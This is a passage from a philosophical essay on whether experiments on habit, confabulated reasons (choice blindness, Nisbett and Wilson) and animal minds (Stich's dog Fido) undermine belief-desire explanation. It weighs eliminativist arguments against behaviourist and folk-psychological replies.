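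In two of the later studies, most participants kept pressing after only one day's practice. The researchers took this as evidence that the task produces habits quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the food. They could take it home, and some may have thought that a high score would please the experimenters.

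Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money instead of food, so that participants now lost some if they pressed the wrong key. Most of the 107 students they analysed stopped pressing it, and three days of practice produced no more habitual pressing than one day did. Those who kept pressing it were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed data from the two earlier studies and found that the people whose appetite for the food had fallen least were the most likely to appear to be acting out of habit.

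Using the earlier results to debunk belief and desire would have been too hasty, because what people wanted and believed explained much of the supposed habit. People do have habits, though. In experiments, people who must respond very fast often fall back on what they have practised, but the same people choose correctly when they have more time.

### Reasons people make up

People can also be wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people couldn't report what had affected their behavior. In one, volunteers did a learning task while receiving painful electric shocks. The experimenters then asked them to repeat it, telling some that the research was very important and others only that the experimenter was curious about what would happen. The second group then learned better and their skin reacted less to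 the shocks, presumably because they had justified continuing by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. But they didn't report significantly less pain than the first group.

In another experiment, from 1970, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen to write them moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week before, these people gave their new opinion, not noticing that they had changed their minds.

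Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When people explain themselves, they rely on general ideas about what is likely to cause what, so their explanations are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

These experiments mostly compared groups, so they couldn't show that any particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to do that. They asked 120 people which of two women's faces was more attractive in each of fifteen pairs of photographs. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it.

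People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They missed switches between very different faces as often as between similar ones. Many gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) later reported similar results with jam and tea, where people detected at most a third of the switches. Even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half the time.

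Some psychologists think that Nisbett and Wilson went too far. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review was selective and that their data may reflect demand characteristics, cues that let participants guess what an experimenter expects. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts their pessimism with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's 1984 argument that what people say about their thinking is a rich source of data. Similarly, people in the face experiment might have spotted the switch and been too embarrassed to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out.

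Even if Nisbett and Wilson were completely right, they would have debunked people's explanations of their own behaviour, not the existence of beliefs. The concept of belief doesn't require people to know why they do things. Nisbett and Wilson themselves explain what people say by the assumptions those people make about causes, and these assumptions are beliefs. Folk psychology can also explain the dark-hair answer. The man falsely believes he is holding the photograph he chose, and he wants to answer the question, so he looks at it for something he might have liked. We need that false belief to explain what he says.

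Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people usually make up the reasons they give for their choices, even in ordinary cases. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for switched faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for faces they had really chosen, so none of these qualities is evidence that a stated reason is true. Made-up reasons would go unnoticed in ordinary cases because there is no switched photograph to reveal them.

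This is a good example of how strange cases can undercut evidence in normal ones. But it undercuts only what people say about their choices, not the choices themselves. Some participants still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, like the one who praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling.

### The argument from contrast cases

Some belief–desire explanations being false doesn't show that all of them are, but enough failures could make the others doubtful. Suppose psychologists tested twenty kinds of behaviour, and belief and desire failed to explain twelve of them. If the twenty had been picked at random, we should expect belief and desire to fail to explain about 60% of the other kinds too. That would still leave many kinds that they do explain. But psychologists' samples aren't random, because they choose cases such as overtrained rats and card tricks where they expect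 belief–desire explanations to fail.

Many of these experiments also identify the failures by contrast with behaviour that belief and desire do explain. We call the overtrained rat's pressing a habit because it continues after the rat has stopped wanting the food, whereas a less practised rat stops. The face experiment involves a mismatch only because the person had preferred the other face. Someone who argued from habits to the conclusion that no rat ever acts on what it wants would be rejecting the comparison that led us to call some pressing a habit.

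A behaviourist can reply that the comparison doesn't need mental words. When rats become ill after eating pellets, some later press less and others don't. We can call the first group "sensitive to devaluation" without mentioning what they want. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the experiment this way, with food worth 1 at first and −1 after the poisoning.

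This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the experiments presuppose beliefs. But "sensitive to devaluation" only restates what the rats did, so the behaviourist still has to explain why the sensitive rats stopped. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* similarly argues that if facts about what an animal thinks were just facts about how it behaves, they couldn't help explain its behaviour.

Past rewards for pressing can't be the reason, because rats that became ill at other times had received the same rewards and kept pressing. The behaviourist can also cite the illness, but then has to explain how feeling sick after eating leads a rat to leave a lever alone. The natural explanation is that something in the rat connects pressing with pellets, and that pellets have lost their appeal. This connection can also be mistaken, since in the final test the rats that still liked pellets kept pressing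 although no more were coming. A state that can be wrong about what a lever does, and that helps to cause pressing, comes close to meeting Posłajko's two conditions for belief.

A determined behaviourist could still call it an association and deny that it is a belief. Perhaps pressing just brings pellets to the rat's mind, without the rat believing that pressing produces them. The contrast can't rule this out, but it does show that evidence against belief and desire in the overtrained rats isn't evidence against them in the other rats. Bouton reports that control shifts from one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, to another as a habit forms. If so, habits and purposeful actions, unlike the heat of a cannon and the heat of a kettle, have partly different causes.

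### When failures add up

An eliminativist may accept all this but object that we are looking at the failures one at a time. Doctors might stop blaming demons for seizures, then for hallucinations, then for tics. After each change, a believer could say that the concept of possession has just become narrower, but eventually it would have no cases left.

Belief could disappear in the same way. People have already stopped attributing it to the sea, and might go on to exclude sunflowers, pigeons, habits and snap judgements. Or we could give up its supposed features one by one. We might first admit that people often don't know why they act, then that their beliefs conflict, then that they don't store beliefs separately, until a belief was only some unspecified thing in the head that affects behaviour.

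Whether partial debunking leads to elimination depends partly on what replaces belief in the cases where it fails to explain behaviour. The doctors' brain-based explanations worked for seizures and then for the other symptoms, until there was nothing left for demons to explain. The explanation of storms, by contrast, never extended to angry neighbours. Habit is a more serious competitor, because people certainly have habits. If psychologists found that direct links between situations and responses explained how people vote, marry and choose jobs better than beliefs and desires do, there would be a serious case for eliminating the concept of belief.

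So far, the line between habit and behaviour explained by belief and desire has moved in both directions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues gave a belief–desire explanation of behaviour that others had attributed to habit. In Bouton's experiments, an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings could make a rat's habit depend on its goal again. Researchers can also predict where belief and desire are likely to fail as explanations, for instance when a reward has become completely predictable. If these concepts were on their way to elimination, they would keep failing to explain cases that their defenders had expected them to explain, and researchers would not later find that they explained any of those cases after all.

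Which features of belief and desire we give up matters much more than how many. Even if people often don't know why they act, we can still use Anna's belief to explain why she went to the door, but we can't if her belief isn't about anything. Giving up the idea that beliefs have content would therefore be much closer to elimination than giving up both self-knowledge and consistency.

### Fido and the bone

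Animals are a borderline case for both kinds of loss. Suppose a dog, Fido, sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and later digs in that spot. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, gives what he considers the best argument on each side.

Fido seems to have beliefs because beliefs explain his behavior in the same way they explain people's. He wants the bone, he saw where it went, and he can even work out that scratching at the door will get his master to open it. Stich adds that if another theory explained dogs' behavior without beliefs, it would be remarkable if nobody could adapt it to people, given how much the two species share. Restricting belief to humans is therefore riskier than no longer attributing it to the sea, because whatever replaced belief in dogs might well replace it in us.

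On the other hand, it's hard to say what Fido believes. He has no idea what bones are for or where they come from. He would take no interest in the collarbone of a blue whale, and a plastic bone with the right flavouring would fool him. We wouldn't say that a person so ignorant of bones had beliefs about them, so it seems wrong to say that Fido believes there is a bone in the yard.

The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that Fido's beliefs have an exact content, which animal psychologists may eventually discover. Stich thinks they never could. Suppose they found exactly which shapes, textures and chemicals make Fido treat something as a bone. Fido still wouldn't believe that an object with those properties was in front of him, since he knows no geometry or chemistry. Stich argues that we can say what someone believes only if they share many of our own beliefs on the subject, which Fido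 doesn't, however much research we do on him.

Fido therefore has states that play the role in behaviour we expect of a belief, but we can't say what their content is. We could insist on both conditions and restrict the concept of belief to creatures who think much as we do. But Stich points out that this might also exclude people from very different cultures, and future scientists whose theories we couldn't understand. Psychologists would then have no use for the concept, because whether something counted as a belief would depend on how much the believer resembled us.

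Or we could keep the role and drop the content. Stich expected this to be one of the first changes if psychologists redesigned the concept of belief for science. He acknowledged that such beliefs would have no clear truth value, and that it would be hard to say what made one inference better than another. Stich saw this as revising the concept, but by Posłajko's standard it would be abandoning it, since a state without content isn't a belief. They could agree about every fact of animal psychology and still disagree about whether these states were beliefs.

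Stich himself concluded that our concept doesn't settle whether Fido has beliefs, because it doesn't mark some features of belief as necessary and others as optional. He borrowed his young son's answer: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

But Stich infers too quickly that Fido's belief has no content because we can't put it into words. If someone has moved the bone, Fido digs in the wrong place, and whatever state led him there was mistaken. A state can be right or wrong about where something is even if no English sentence captures it exactly. Hurley similarly argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can have reasons for acting that are tied to particular situations, without having full concepts. If that is right, we can keep content and give up only the assumption that we can always express it. This would revise the concept of belief without denying that Fido or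 humans have beliefs.
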